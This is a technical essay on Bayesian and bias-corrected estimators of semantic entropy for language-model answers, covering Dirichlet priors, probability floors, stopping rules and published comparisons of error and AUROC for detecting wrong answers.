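Each sampled answer with meaning j multiplies the density by bⱼ, the probability of drawing that meaning. After n answers, of which nⱼ have meaning j, the exponent of bⱼ is α + nⱼ − 1, so the updated belief is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters α + nⱼ. The prior acts like α imaginary answers for every meaning. With K = 6 and α = 1, the parameters in the worked example are 7, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 16. The mean probability under this belief is 7/16, or 0.438, for A and 1/16, or 0.063, for each of E and F. The true probabilities are 0.50 for A and 0.05 for each of E and F.

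### The average entropy in closed form

The average entropy under this belief needs no simulation:

E[H] = ψ(n + Kα + 1) − Σ (nⱼ + α)/(n + Kα) × ψ(nⱼ + α + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The formula follows from two facts. Multiplying a Dirichlet density by bⱼ gives, up to a constant factor, another Dirichlet density with the j-th parameter raised by one. The average of log bⱼ under a Dirichlet distribution is ψ of the j-th parameter minus ψ of the sum of all parameters. Together they give the average of bⱼ log bⱼ, and the average entropy is minus the sum of these averages over j.

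For a whole number m, ψ(m + 1) equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m minus a constant, which cancels. With K = 6 and α = 1, the leading term becomes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16 = 3.381. The weighted sum is (7 × 2.593 + 3 × 1.833 + 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 + 1 + 1)/16 = 1.978. Subtracting this from the leading term gives an estimate of 1.403, and the true entropy is 1.429.

The formula goes back to Wolpert and Wolf, who derived it for α = 1 in *Estimating Functions of Probability Distributions from a Finite Set of Samples*. They warn against computing the average share of each meaning and then taking the entropy of those averages. In the example, this shortcut gives 1.542. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average distribution is at least as high as the average entropy.

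### How much the prior decides at ten answers

The same ten answers give very different estimates for different values of K. The table uses a prior weight of 1.

| Assumed K | Average entropy before any answer | After ten answers | Standard deviation after ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.083 | 1.134 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 1.450 | 1.403 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 2.598 | 2.473 | 0.141 |

In each row, ten answers change the estimate by at most 0.13, while changing K from 4 to 20 changes it by 1.34. With K = 6, the estimate was already close to the true entropy before the model gave any answers, so the sample contributed little to the good result. With K = 20, the estimate is more than seven standard deviations above the true entropy. The standard deviation measures uncertainty only within the assumptions, and the assumed K is wrong.

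The prior weight matters as well:

| Prior weight α | K = 4 | K = 6 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.985 | 1.038 | 1.366 |
| 0.5 | 1.066 | 1.252 | 2.130 |
| 1 | 1.134 | 1.403 | 2.473 |

With K = 20, the prior adds twenty imaginary answers to the ten real ones if α = 1, and two if α = 0.1.

Ten identical answers show the effect most clearly. Counting gives an entropy of zero, while the Bayesian estimate with α = 1 is 0.25 for K = 2 and 0.99 for K = 6. For K = 2, the one unseen meaning still has an expected probability of 1/12, and for K = 6, the five unseen meanings together have 5/16. Both estimates are well above zero even though the model gave the same answer every time. Each averages over every distribution the prior allows, including many that would rarely produce such a sample.

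### A floor under each probability

So far the estimate uses only the cluster counts. When token probabilities are available, Ciosek and colleagues add a constraint. The probability of a meaning cannot be lower than the total probability of its distinct strings in the sample:

bⱼ ≥ Σ p(s), over the distinct sampled strings s with meaning j

In the worked example, A must have a probability of at least 0.40, B at least 0.12, C at least 0.06 and D at least 0.03. Keeping only the divisions that satisfy all four minimums and rescaling their density gives a truncated Dirichlet distribution. The paper describes this step as key to its good empirical results.

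The likelihood-weighted estimator rescales the same four sums and assumes that their proportions are right, whereas the constraint uses each sum only as a floor, or lower bound, on the probability of its meaning. If the model can word a meaning in 500 ways and the sample contains five of them, the floor for that meaning is low and the counts still determine most of its estimated probability. Computing the floors requires complete string probabilities, including the end token, rather than length-normalised scores.

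The floors also limit the unseen meanings. They add up to 0.61, so everything the sample missed can have at most 0.39. Numerical integration with α = 1 gives the following estimates for the example:

| Assumed K | Counts only | Counts and floors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 2.47 | 2.06 |

For K = 20, the counts alone give the sixteen unseen meanings 53% of the probability on average, and adding the floors reduces that to about 29%. The estimate is still too high, but the wrong K now causes a smaller error.

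The floors help most when all the sampled answers agree. Suppose all ten answers are the same string. If its probability is 0.9, the estimate for K = 6 falls from 0.99 to about 0.38, but if its probability is 0.3, the estimate stays at 0.99. Long answers gain little from the floors, because a full sentence usually has such a low probability that its floor excludes almost nothing.

The posterior counts each draw of the string a1 as evidence for A, so luck in the draws still affects the estimate. This is hard to justify strictly. The sample contains a1 four times, but its probability is known to be 0.30, so drawing it four times instead of three provides no further information about how probable A is.

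### Computing the truncated average

The digamma formula does not hold for the truncated belief, so Ciosek and colleagues approximate the average with importance sampling, which reweights draws from a distribution that is easier to sample.

The convenient distribution is uniform over the divisions that satisfy the floors. Drawing from it is easy, because this region is a smaller copy of the full set of divisions: draw K random shares that sum to one, multiply each by 0.39, and add the floors. Each draw bᵢ then gets a weight equal to its density under the untruncated posterior, p(bᵢ), and the estimate is

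Σ p(bᵢ) H(bᵢ) / Σ p(bᵢ)

Ordinary importance sampling would also need the total posterior probability of the permitted region, which is unknown. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it. This introduces a small bias, which disappears as the number of draws grows. The same draws also give the average of H², which is used to compute the variance.

When α is below 1, the density grows without limit as the share of an unseen meaning approaches zero. A few draws with tiny shares can then get very large weights, so the average may take longer to settle. But extra draws take little computing time. Generating the answers for the paper took more than a week on one graphics processor, while the entropy estimation took about 12 minutes without one.

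### A belief about the number of meanings

The number of meanings, K, is unknown for a new question, so the estimator also needs a prior on K. Ciosek and colleagues estimate this prior from 200 training questions for each pair of model and question set. They sampled 100 answers to each question and set the prior probability of each K to the fraction of training questions with that many meanings. If 30 of the 200 questions had four meanings, then K = 4 has a prior probability of 0.15.

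Learning the belief therefore requires up to 20,000 answers for each pair. This is done only once, but it assumes that later questions resemble the training questions. The original problem also remains to a lesser degree, because even 100 answers can miss rare meanings, which makes the learned values of K too low for some questions.

For a new question, the estimator discards every K smaller than the number of clusters in the sample. It computes the truncated average and variance for each remaining K and combines them:

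E[H] = average over K of E[H | K]

Var[H] = average over K of Var[H | K] + variance over K of E[H | K]

Suppose K is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 20 in the worked example. With α = 1 and without the floors, the combined estimate is 1.670. The average variance for a given K is 0.023, while the variance between the three estimates is 0.335. Not knowing K therefore accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total variance, and the combined standard deviation of 0.60 reflects the uncertainty much better than the 0.14 from assuming K = 20.

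The paper's text conditions on "at least" the observed number of meanings, but its formula requires K to be strictly greater than that number. The formula would therefore rule out the possibility that the sample contains every meaning. For ten identical answers, it would exclude K = 1, the case of a model with only one answer. The pseudocode combines values of K starting from the observed number, so the text probably gives the intended condition.

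As written, the method uses the sample only to discard small values of K and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. A full Bayesian update would also weight each K by how well it predicts the counts. With α = 1, a sample with cluster sizes 6, 2, 1 and 1 is about twenty times less probable under K = 20 than under K = 6. The update would change the weights for K = 4, 6 and 20 from a third each to 0.40, 0.57 and 0.03, and lower the estimate from 1.670 to 1.325.

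The full update is not clearly safer than the simple rule. If K is equally likely to be 1 or 6 and the sample has ten identical answers, the simple rule estimates 0.50 and the full update 0.002. The full update is so low because α = 1 makes it very unlikely that a model with six possible meanings would repeat one of them ten times. Real models often put most of their probability on one meaning, so the full update would be too confident unless the prior weight also allowed for this.

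### When to stop sampling

The researcher can use the variance of the belief to decide how many answers to draw. They set a tolerance γ, update the belief after each answer, and stop sampling once Var[H] is at most γ. The estimate is then the average of H under the current belief.

The paper prints the rule backwards. Its formula continues sampling "until" the variance is at least γ, and the inequality in the last line of the pseudocode loop points the same way. Taken literally, this would stop sampling at once when the entropy was still very uncertain and continue when the estimate had settled. The intended direction is clear from the surrounding text, which says that a larger γ means accepting worse estimates and using fewer answers.

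The rule samples more answers for some questions than for others. Suppose K = 6 and the tolerance is 0.01. If the first answer to a question has probability 0.99, its meaning has at least that probability, so the entropy must lie between 0 and 0.072. Its variance is therefore at most 0.0013, and sampling stops after one answer. If the first answer to another question has probability 0.3, the entropy can be anywhere between 0 and 1.74. The variance stays well above the tolerance, so the model has to answer again.

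A fixed budget would give every question the same number of answers, including the many for which one answer was enough. Ciosek and colleagues instead vary the number by question, and report matching the detection quality of Farquhar and colleagues with 59% as many answers.

The rule depends on the variance reflecting the real error. In the worked example with K = 20 and no floors, the variance after ten answers is 0.020, so a tolerance of 0.02 would stop the sampling with an estimate more than 1.0 too high. The belief about K partly protects against this, because the variance rises when different values of K give different estimates. There is no similar belief about α, which stays fixed at 0.5.

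### Why one answer is already informative

With a single answer, counting estimates zero entropy for every question, and the Dirichlet belief alone can't tell questions apart either. The prior treats all meanings alike, so the average entropy after one answer is the same as before sampling, whichever meaning that answer has. With α = 1, it is 0.50 for K = 2 and 1.45 for K = 6.

All the information in a single answer comes from its probability. These are the estimates after one answer, with α = 1:

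| Probability of the answer | K = 2 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An answer with probability 0.99 rules out nearly all high-entropy distributions, while one with probability 0.3 rules out few. Even with only one answer, the score therefore separates questions the model answers confidently from the rest, and Ciosek and colleagues found it often competitive as a detector in that case. They call this counterintuitive, since with one answer there is nothing for an entailment model to group.

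If a sampled answer has a high probability, the entropy must be low, but a low probability can come from uncertainty about the meaning or from a meaning with many wordings. With only one answer, the estimator cannot distinguish these two cases, and it ranks questions by string probability alone. Later answers help because they show whether different strings share a meaning.

### The dispute over the prior

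Statisticians were arguing about the Dirichlet prior long before anyone applied it to language models. Wolpert and Wolf argued in its favour that, if the true distribution is itself a random draw from the prior, the average entropy under the posterior has the smallest mean squared error of any estimator. They compare this estimate with counting in an example with two possible outcomes. After two identical draws, their estimate is 0.458, while counting gives zero. After four draws of one outcome and one of the other, their estimate is 0.533 and counting gives 0.500.

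That guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for each distribution. Wolpert and Wolf point out that the Bayesian estimate is too low for every sample if all outcomes are equally likely, and too high for every sample if one outcome has all the probability. They chose the uniform prior for ease of explanation and urge readers to pick a prior that suits their problem.

In *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek criticize all Dirichlet priors with a fixed weight, because a prior that looks neutral about the probabilities can strongly favor certain entropy values. They write that "fixing β specifies the entropy almost uniquely", where β is the prior weight.

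This happens because entropy is a sum over all the outcomes. When there are many outcomes, the random variations in the individual terms mostly cancel, so nearly every distribution drawn from the prior has about the same entropy. With 1,000 outcomes and a weight of 1, the entropy could be anything from 0 to 6.91, but under the prior its mean is 6.49 and its standard deviation is 0.017. The estimate stays close to that mean until the sample covers the distribution well. A weight of 0.5, which Ciosek and colleagues use, is one of the common choices that Nemenman and colleagues criticise.

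The problem is milder for semantic entropy when there are few meanings. With six meanings and a weight of 1, the prior standard deviation of the entropy is 0.175, and the entropy can range from 0 to 1.79. This prior is still narrow enough to explain why ten answers moved the estimate so little.

Nemenman and colleagues fix this by averaging over all values of the prior weight α. The mean entropy under the prior for a given α, written ξ(α), rises from zero to log K as α grows. If each α is weighted in proportion to the slope of ξ, all entropies between zero and log K are about equally likely before any data are seen. Once the answers are counted, the values of α that predict the counts well get more weight in the average.

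In the worked example, without the floors, this mixture gives about 1.3 for K = 6 and 1.5 for K = 20, compared with 1.40 and 2.47 for the fixed weight of 1. For K = 20 the ten answers favour values of α near 0.1, because an even division among twenty meanings would rarely produce a cluster of six. The mixture does slightly worse than the fixed weight when K is right, and far better when K is too large.

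In tests with 1,000 possible outcomes, Nemenman and colleagues reached errors of about 10% with only 30 samples for the distributions that resembled their prior. The method uses coincidences, because the number of repeated outcomes in a small sample indicates how spread out the distribution is. They acknowledge that it can fail when the data favour no particular α, or when they favour values so close to zero that the result is close to the counted estimate.

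Arora and colleagues' study of grammatical gender and adjectives supports the criticism on real data. The fixed-weight estimator gave a stronger relation between the two than plain counting did in six of seven languages, while the mixture gave the weakest relation of all the estimators in every language. In Polish, the estimated relation was 34.7% of the possible maximum with the fixed weight, 30.5% with counting and 17.1% with the mixture. The true values are unknown, but in a separate test with known entropies, the mixture was the most accurate estimator for all five languages with 10,000 samples. With 100 samples, the smallest size tested, it was the most accurate for only one.

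*Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) raises the same objection, that a fixed weight produces incorrect estimates with low variance. An adaptive sampling rule that relies on the variance to decide when to stop would then stop too early. *Inference of entropies of discrete random variables with unknown cardinalities* generalizes the remedy to choosing a prior that is flat over the entropy instead of one that looks reasonable for the probabilities.

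The mixture still requires K, the number of possible meanings. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (Archer, Park and Pillow, 2013) removes that requirement by allowing infinitely many outcomes. It starts from the Dirichlet process, the result of letting K grow while the total prior weight Kα stays fixed at a number c. All unseen meanings together then count as c imaginary answers. For the worked example, the average entropy is 1.229 with c = 1, 1.462 with c = 2 and 2.005 with c = 5.

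The choice of c has replaced the choice of K, and Archer and colleagues show that a fixed c also implies a narrow prior over the entropy. They use a more general process with a second parameter, which allows many rare outcomes whose probabilities decline as a power law. They mix over both parameters to make the prior over the entropy approximately flat. They prove that the resulting estimator converges to the true entropy for a large class of distributions, even when the number of outcomes is finite.

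Ciosek and colleagues cite this work but learn K from data instead of using its infinite framework. This answers part of the criticism by Nemenman and colleagues, who reject fixed priors when no strong advance knowledge supports them, because 200 training questions provide such knowledge about K. The same questions could also provide it about α, since 100 answers per question show how unevenly a model typically divides its probability. A prior learned this way might also suit language models better than a flat one, because many questions have an entropy near zero.

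### The test of the prior weight

Ciosek and colleagues tested prior weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on one model, Llama 2, and one question set, TriviaQA. They found their method insensitive to the choice and used 0.5 in all other experiments.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the test measured how well the estimates detect wrong answers, which depends only on how they rank the questions. In the worked example with K = 20 and no floors, the same three weights give estimates from 1.366 to 2.473, depending on α. Every question starts from the same belief about K, so changing α probably moves most estimates in the same direction and leaves much of the ranking intact. When the answers are short, the floors further reduce the effect of α.

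The stopping rule is not protected in this way, because it compares the variance with a fixed tolerance. If a different α changes the variance, the same tolerance leads to a different number of sampled answers, so a researcher who changes the prior weight has to set γ again.

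## How close the estimates come to the large-sample value

The test of the prior weight measured only how well the estimates rank questions. Measuring their accuracy requires comparing them with a reference entropy, which is estimated from a much larger sample because the true value is unknown. McCabe and colleagues made this comparison in their study of the semantic alphabet size, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

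### Ten answers against a hundred

McCabe and colleagues tested five open instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets. Questions in HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 have one correct answer. BioASQ, a biomedical set, has up to 15 reference answers per question, and POTATO, their own set, has 131 questions with many acceptable answers. To limit computation, they used only the first quarter of HotpotQA and a random fifth of SQuAD 2.0. This left about 9,000 questions across the four sets. Each model answered each question 100 times, for a total of about 4.5 million answers.

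They sampled the answers at temperature 1 and grouped them with a small entailment model. The reference is the likelihood-weighted entropy of all 100 answers. They computed three estimates from ten answers. Each cell below gives the mean squared error over the questions, relative to the reference, for the discrete estimator, Chao–Shen and the hybrid, in that order.

| Question set | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mistral v0.3 (7B) | Phi 3.5 (3.8B) |
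|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.46 / 0.39 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.47 / 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.68 / 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 0.60 / 0.50 | 1.37 / 0.86 / 0.68 | 1.43 / 0.91 / 0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.39 / 0.30 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.24 | 0.62 / 0.51 / 0.42 | 1.71 / 0.94 / 0.71 | 1.91 / 1.58 / 0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64 / 0.96 / 0.78 | 1.79 / 1.10 / 0.69 | 1.68 / 1.06 / 0.80 | 2.04 / 1.31 / 0.73 | 1.82 / 0.99 / 0.83 |

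In all 20 cells, counting has the largest error and the hybrid the smallest, with Chao–Shen in between. The average error is 1.04 for counting, 0.70 for Chao–Shen and 0.51 for the hybrid. The hybrid's error is 31% to 64% lower than that of counting, and it helps most on BioASQ, where the errors are largest.

The hybrid's errors are still large. The root mean squared error, which measures the typical distance from the reference, falls from 0.68 with counting to 0.55 with the hybrid for Gemma 2 on HotpotQA, and from 1.43 to 0.85 for Mistral on BioASQ. An error of 0.85 is more than a third of 2.303, the highest value that counting can return for ten answers.

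The 95% intervals of counting and the hybrid are clearly separate in 17 of the 20 cells. The other three are all on POTATO, which has few questions. Chao–Shen can be very unstable. For Phi 3.5 on POTATO, its error is 1.58 ± 0.55, compared with 0.73 ± 0.11 for the hybrid. Chao–Shen's interval implies that the squared errors of individual questions have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a few very large errors probably account for most of the average.

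### From five answers to a hundred

McCabe and colleagues also divided each estimate by the reference and plotted the average ratio for samples of 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 answers. Counting gives ratios below 1 at the usual sample sizes, and the hybrid's ratios are closer to 1 over a range of sizes. In the worked example, a hundred answers would give an average counted entropy of about 1.40. With that as the reference, the ratio for counting would be 0.66 with five answers, 0.82 with ten and 0.92 with twenty.

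Part of the rise towards 1 follows from the design, because the smaller samples appear to come from the same 100 answers as the reference. At 100 answers, the weighted estimate therefore equals the reference, whatever the true entropy is.

Gemma 3 on POTATO is an exception, with the hybrid's average ratio slightly above 1. McCabe and colleagues trace this to the three questions with two meanings in 100 answers, on which the hybrid was at least ten times the reference. The hybrid still exceeded the reference when they computed it from all 100 answers, so a small sample can't fully explain the gap. When entropy is computed from counts, two meanings in 100 answers give at least 0.056, the value for a 99 to 1 split. All three references were below 0.05 and one was below 0.005, so the weighting must have given the rare meaning much less than its share of the answers. For a 99 to 1 split, the hybrid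 gives about 0.09 unless ambiguous links between answers raise its estimate of the number of meanings. Part of the tenfold gap therefore comes from the difference between counting answers and weighting them.

An average of ratios is also very sensitive to questions with a very small reference value. Ten answers split nine to one give a Chao–Shen estimate of 0.526. If the reference is 0.005, the ratio is 105, and this one question raises the average over 131 questions by 0.8. It adds only 0.002 to the mean squared error, so the hybrid can still have the lowest error for Gemma 3 on POTATO. When McCabe and colleagues left out questions with a reference below 0.005, Gemma 3 showed the same pattern as the other models.

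### Weighted and counted shares nearly coincide

The reference uses likelihood weights, while the three estimators in the table use only counts. McCabe and colleagues measured how much the cluster shares from these two methods differ, using ten answers per question. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. It averages below 0.01 in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and its highest average is 0.018, for Llama 3.1 on BioASQ. The total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, averages between 0.001 and 0.053.

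The two estimators give nearly the same entropy because their shares are nearly the same. Neither leaves any probability for meanings the sample missed. McCabe and colleagues found that the weighted estimate is about as low as the counted one, and they describe this close agreement as surprising, since the weights contain information that the counts lack.

### Whether length normalisation explains it

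The near-identity is hard to reconcile with the formula that McCabe and colleagues print, which weights each cluster by the plain probabilities of its answers. Their sum runs over the sampled answers, so a repeated string counts each time. For the ten answers of the worked example, the four versions of the weighting differ from the counted shares as follows:

| Weights | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Total variation distance |
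|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, every copy | 0.241 | 0.270 |
| Probabilities, each string once | 0.023 | 0.056 |
| Length-normalised, every copy | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Length-normalised, each string once | 0.088 | 0.208 |

The version in the printed formula diverges most from the counts, and the length-normalised version that includes every copy diverges least. Longer answers widen the gap. Suppose a sample contains two fifteen-token sentences with different meanings, and the typical token probability is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. The first sentence is 75 times more probable, so plain probabilities give weights of 0.987 and 0.013, and the divergence from equal shares is 1.48. Length-normalised scores give weights of 0.571 and 0.429 and a divergence of 0.010, which is about the size of the averages McCabe and colleagues report.

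When all the sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, the divergence is zero under any weighting, which brings the averages down. That can't explain the low divergence on BioASQ, where four of the five models have a value of 0.005 or less even though the large errors of counting suggest that the answers to most questions have several meanings. Ciosek and colleagues provide indirect support from tests with five answers, in which the AUROC of the length-normalised version stayed close to that of counting, while the version with plain probabilities differed from it by up to 0.045.

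The Gemma 3 question with a reference value below 0.005 suggests the opposite. For a 99 to 1 split to give such a low entropy, the rare answer's score must be less than 6% of the average score of the others. Plain probabilities easily differ by that much, but length-normalised scores do so only if the rare answer is a token or two long, which is possible on POTATO because its questions can have one-word answers.

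The paper's published code could settle the question. The README of lucasmccabe's *esa* names the notebook that compares the two kinds of share, but doesn't explain how the notebook scores the answers. The README's short example groups four answers into clusters of 2, 1 and 1 and prints a plug-in entropy of 1.04 and a hybrid entropy of 1.76. These figures match natural logarithms and the Chao–Shen formula with a coverage of 0.5. The example contains no answer probabilities, so it doesn't show how answers are weighted. Length normalisation remains the most likely explanation. If it is correct, the near-identity applies to normalised scores and would not show that sequence probabilities themselves carry no extra information.

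### How far to trust the reference

The reference is also a plug-in estimate, so it is probably too low. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) derives the same leading bias term as the first-order formula for counting. With 100 answers, that term is only −0.025 for the six meanings in the worked example. Chance variation in the reference is larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, but the reference is good enough for questions of this kind.

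The reference value is less reliable for questions with many meanings. Suppose a model chooses evenly among 50 meanings, so the true entropy is 3.912. The average counted entropy is 2.18 with ten answers and 3.63 with a hundred. The squared gap between these averages is 2.1, close to the error of 2.04 that McCabe and colleagues measured for counting with Mistral on BioASQ. The hundred-answer reference would be 0.28 too low, and the ten-answer count's squared error against the true entropy would be 3.0. The comparison is crude, because the hybrid's error would be only about 0.1 in this example, far below the 0.73 that they measured. Real questions must be much more mixed, and the reference will be worse than this for some and better for others.

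A reference that is too low biases the comparison towards counting. If the hybrid's estimate is higher than the counted one by g, and the true entropy is higher than the reference by d, scoring against the true entropy would increase the hybrid's advantage in squared error by 2dg. The hybrid's lead is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

Errors in grouping affect the reference in the opposite direction. Suppose a model always gives the same meaning, but the entailment model puts six of its 100 answers each in its own cluster. Without weighting, the reference would be 0.33 instead of zero, and an estimator that correctly returned zero would count as too low. The likelihood weights are also a problem, because adding the likelihood of every sampled copy of an answer gives an estimate that doesn't converge to semantic entropy, however large the sample is. This may matter little on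 average, because the weights were close to the counts with ten answers. Computing the reference from the counts of the 100 answers would have avoided the problem.

### The argument from information gain

McCabe and colleagues justify sampling 100 answers by measuring how much information each successive group of ten adds about the distribution over meanings. For every model and question set, the gain is largest for the first ten answers and becomes small well before the hundredth. They conclude that 100 answers represent the true entropy adequately.

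Low gains do not imply convergence. The gain for the first ten answers equals their plug-in entropy, so each later gain is presumably the rise in that estimate. If a model gives a new meaning every time, the plug-in entropy of n answers is log n. The first ten answers then add 2.303, the second ten add 0.693 and the last ten add only 0.105, even though no meaning has repeated. If the model instead chooses evenly among 722 meanings, the number of acceptable answers to one POTATO question, the reference averages 4.51 while the true entropy is 6.58, and the last ten answers still add only about 0.1.

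The argument is stronger for questions with few meanings, because the gain falls towards zero faster than it would under log n growth. Telling the cases apart would require comparing the measured gains with this logarithmic curve, or counting how many of the last answers added a new meaning.

One can estimate the second quantity from the figures of Pan and colleagues, who drew 100 answers per question and took smaller samples from them. The average error of their observed cluster count is therefore the average number of meanings that appear only in the remaining answers, which is 2.66 for samples of 25 and 1.54 for samples of 50. So about 4.5% of the answers between the 25th and the 50th had a new meaning, as did about 3% of those between the 50th and the 100th. Some of these may be grouping errors. But if 2% of the probability were still unseen after 100 answers, divided among meanings with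 a probability of 0.5% each, those meanings would contribute about 0.1 to the true entropy.

### Other tests of accuracy

Theory gives little assurance that an estimate from 100 answers is close to the true entropy. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) assumes a generator with fixed cluster probabilities, so that a true entropy exists, and bounds the error of its estimate with probability at least 1 − 3/n, where n is the number of answers. One part of the bound covers the sampling of answers and another covers errors in grouping them. The sampling part shrinks more slowly. For K meanings, it contains the factor K√(log(2Kn)/2n), which is 1.13 for six meanings and 100 answers, and this is multiplied by another factor that depends on the rarest meaning. The bound therefore proves that the estimate converges, but it is too loose to guarantee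 the accuracy of a reference value computed from 100 answers.

Simulations avoid the problem because the researcher chooses the distribution and knows its entropy. In simulations by Bastos and Montalvão and by Arora and colleagues, methods that allow for unseen outcomes have lower errors when there are many outcomes and few samples, which agrees with the ranking in McCabe and colleagues' table.

Pan and colleagues measured how accurately the methods estimate the number of meanings, not the entropy. With ten answers, SHADE and the hybrid have almost the same mean absolute error, but SHADE has a lower root mean squared error (4.25 against 4.70), so it seems to avoid some of the hybrid's largest errors. An error in the number of meanings may cause only a small error in the entropy, because the missing meanings may have very little probability.

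Ciosek and colleagues measured the quality of their Bayesian estimates by AUROC, so their main results don't show how close the estimates come to a large-sample entropy. However, they generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions for each of their 12 combinations of model and question set. With the answers to the 800 test questions in each combination, one could score the Bayesian estimate in the same way as the three in the table, without running a language model again.

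## Whether better estimates catch more wrong answers

With ten sampled answers, the hybrid estimator's mean squared error was about half that of counting. The lower error helps flag wrong answers only if it also changes which questions get the highest scores, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

### Which errors lower the AUROC

A bias that all questions share leaves their order unchanged and costs nothing, but ties do lower the AUROC. With two answers per question, counting returns 0 if they agree and 0.693 if they differ. Let d_w be the share of wrongly answered questions on which the two samples differ in meaning, and d_r the same share for correctly answered questions. Since each tie counts as half, the AUROC is

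(1 + d_w − d_r)/2

If d_w is 0.6 and d_r is 0.3, the AUROC is 0.65, and 46% of the pairs are ties. A finer score that ordered 70% of those tied pairs correctly would raise the AUROC to 0.742 without changing any other pair.

Chance variation can also rank two questions in the wrong order. Suppose their true entropies are 0.9 and 1.1, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.26, roughly that of the counting estimate in the worked example with ten answers. The order will be wrong about 29% of the time. With twenty answers and a standard deviation of 0.18, this falls to 22%. A correction that removes bias but adds variance can therefore make the ranking worse.

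A correction for unseen meanings can also reorder questions, because it raises some scores more than others. With five answers, the Chao–Shen formula changes the scores as follows:

| Cluster sizes | Discrete estimate | Chao–Shen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| 3, 2 | 0.673 | 0.707 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.950 | 1.490 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.055 | 1.357 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.332 | 2.282 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.609 | undefined |

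The correction raises every score above zero but changes the order of only two neighbouring pairs. A 4–1 split now scores higher than a 3–2 split, and a 3–1–1 split scores higher than a 2–2–1 split. If samples of five different meanings still rank highest, the AUROC can change only through these two swaps. The first swap helps if answers with a 4–1 split are wrong more often than answers with a 3–2 split. Entropy theory does not determine whether they are, so only an experiment can show whether the correction helps.

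### The Bayesian estimator against counting and weighting

Ciosek and colleagues measured detection of wrong answers with one to ten answers per question. They tested Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Mistral Small (24 billion) on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (real search queries) and SVAMP (short arithmetic problems). For each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, they used 100 stored answers, sampled at temperature 1, to each of the 800 questions they had not used for the prior.

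The researchers used each score to judge an answer generated in a separate run at temperature 0.1. They graded that answer by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, using a threshold of 0.5. To simulate smaller sample sizes, they drew answers from the stored 100 with replacement, so about 37% of samples of ten contain the same stored answer more than once. These repeats make the model look slightly more consistent than it is, which affects all the estimators.

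Here are the AUROCs for Llama 2 on Natural Questions:

| Answers | Bayesian | Counted | Weighted, plain probabilities | Weighted, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.723 | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| 5 | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.701 | 0.725 |
| 8 | 0.761 | 0.749 | 0.722 | 0.742 |

The averages over all 12 combinations follow the same pattern:

| Answers | Bayesian | Counted | Weighted, plain probabilities | Weighted, length-normalised |
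|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.677 | 0.696 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.745 | 0.765 |

The Bayesian estimator's average lead over counting shrinks from 0.203 with one answer to 0.072 with two and 0.016 with five. With five answers it is still ahead in all 12 combinations, by 0.003 to 0.029.

With nine answers, the Bayesian estimator no longer leads consistently. For Mistral, it beats counting by 0.010 on Natural Questions, 0.008 on SVAMP and 0.002 on SQuAD, but trails by 0.006 on TriviaQA. With ten answers, its average AUROC is 0.797. It then leads length-normalised weighting by 0.017 to 0.021 on Natural Questions, depending on the model, and by 0.008 to 0.011 on SQuAD, but trails by 0.004 on SVAMP with Mistral.

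Most of the Bayesian estimate's advantage with very few answers must come from the sequence probabilities. With two answers, a Bayesian estimate that used only the cluster counts would have two possible values, one for agreement and a higher one for disagreement. It would rank the questions exactly as counting does and have the same AUROC, so the whole lead of 0.072 comes from the floors that the sequence probabilities set on the probability of each meaning. The same holds for the lead with one answer. The published tables don't include a version without the floors, so it is unclear how much the Dirichlet belief adds with five or ten answers.

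The margins of error in these tables are too narrow for comparing results across studies, because they come from redrawing the answers while keeping the questions fixed. The two baselines that don't use the sampled answers therefore have margins of zero. If half of 800 questions have wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.017 from the choice of questions alone. Two methods tested on the same questions share most of that error, so the consistent lead with five answers is stronger evidence than its size suggests.

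### Asking the model directly

One baseline, P(True), prompts the model to assess whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the score. For Llama 2, it did worse than chance on all four question sets, with AUROCs of 0.436 to 0.469. For Llama 3.2, its AUROC ranged from 0.414 on SVAMP to 0.710 on TriviaQA.

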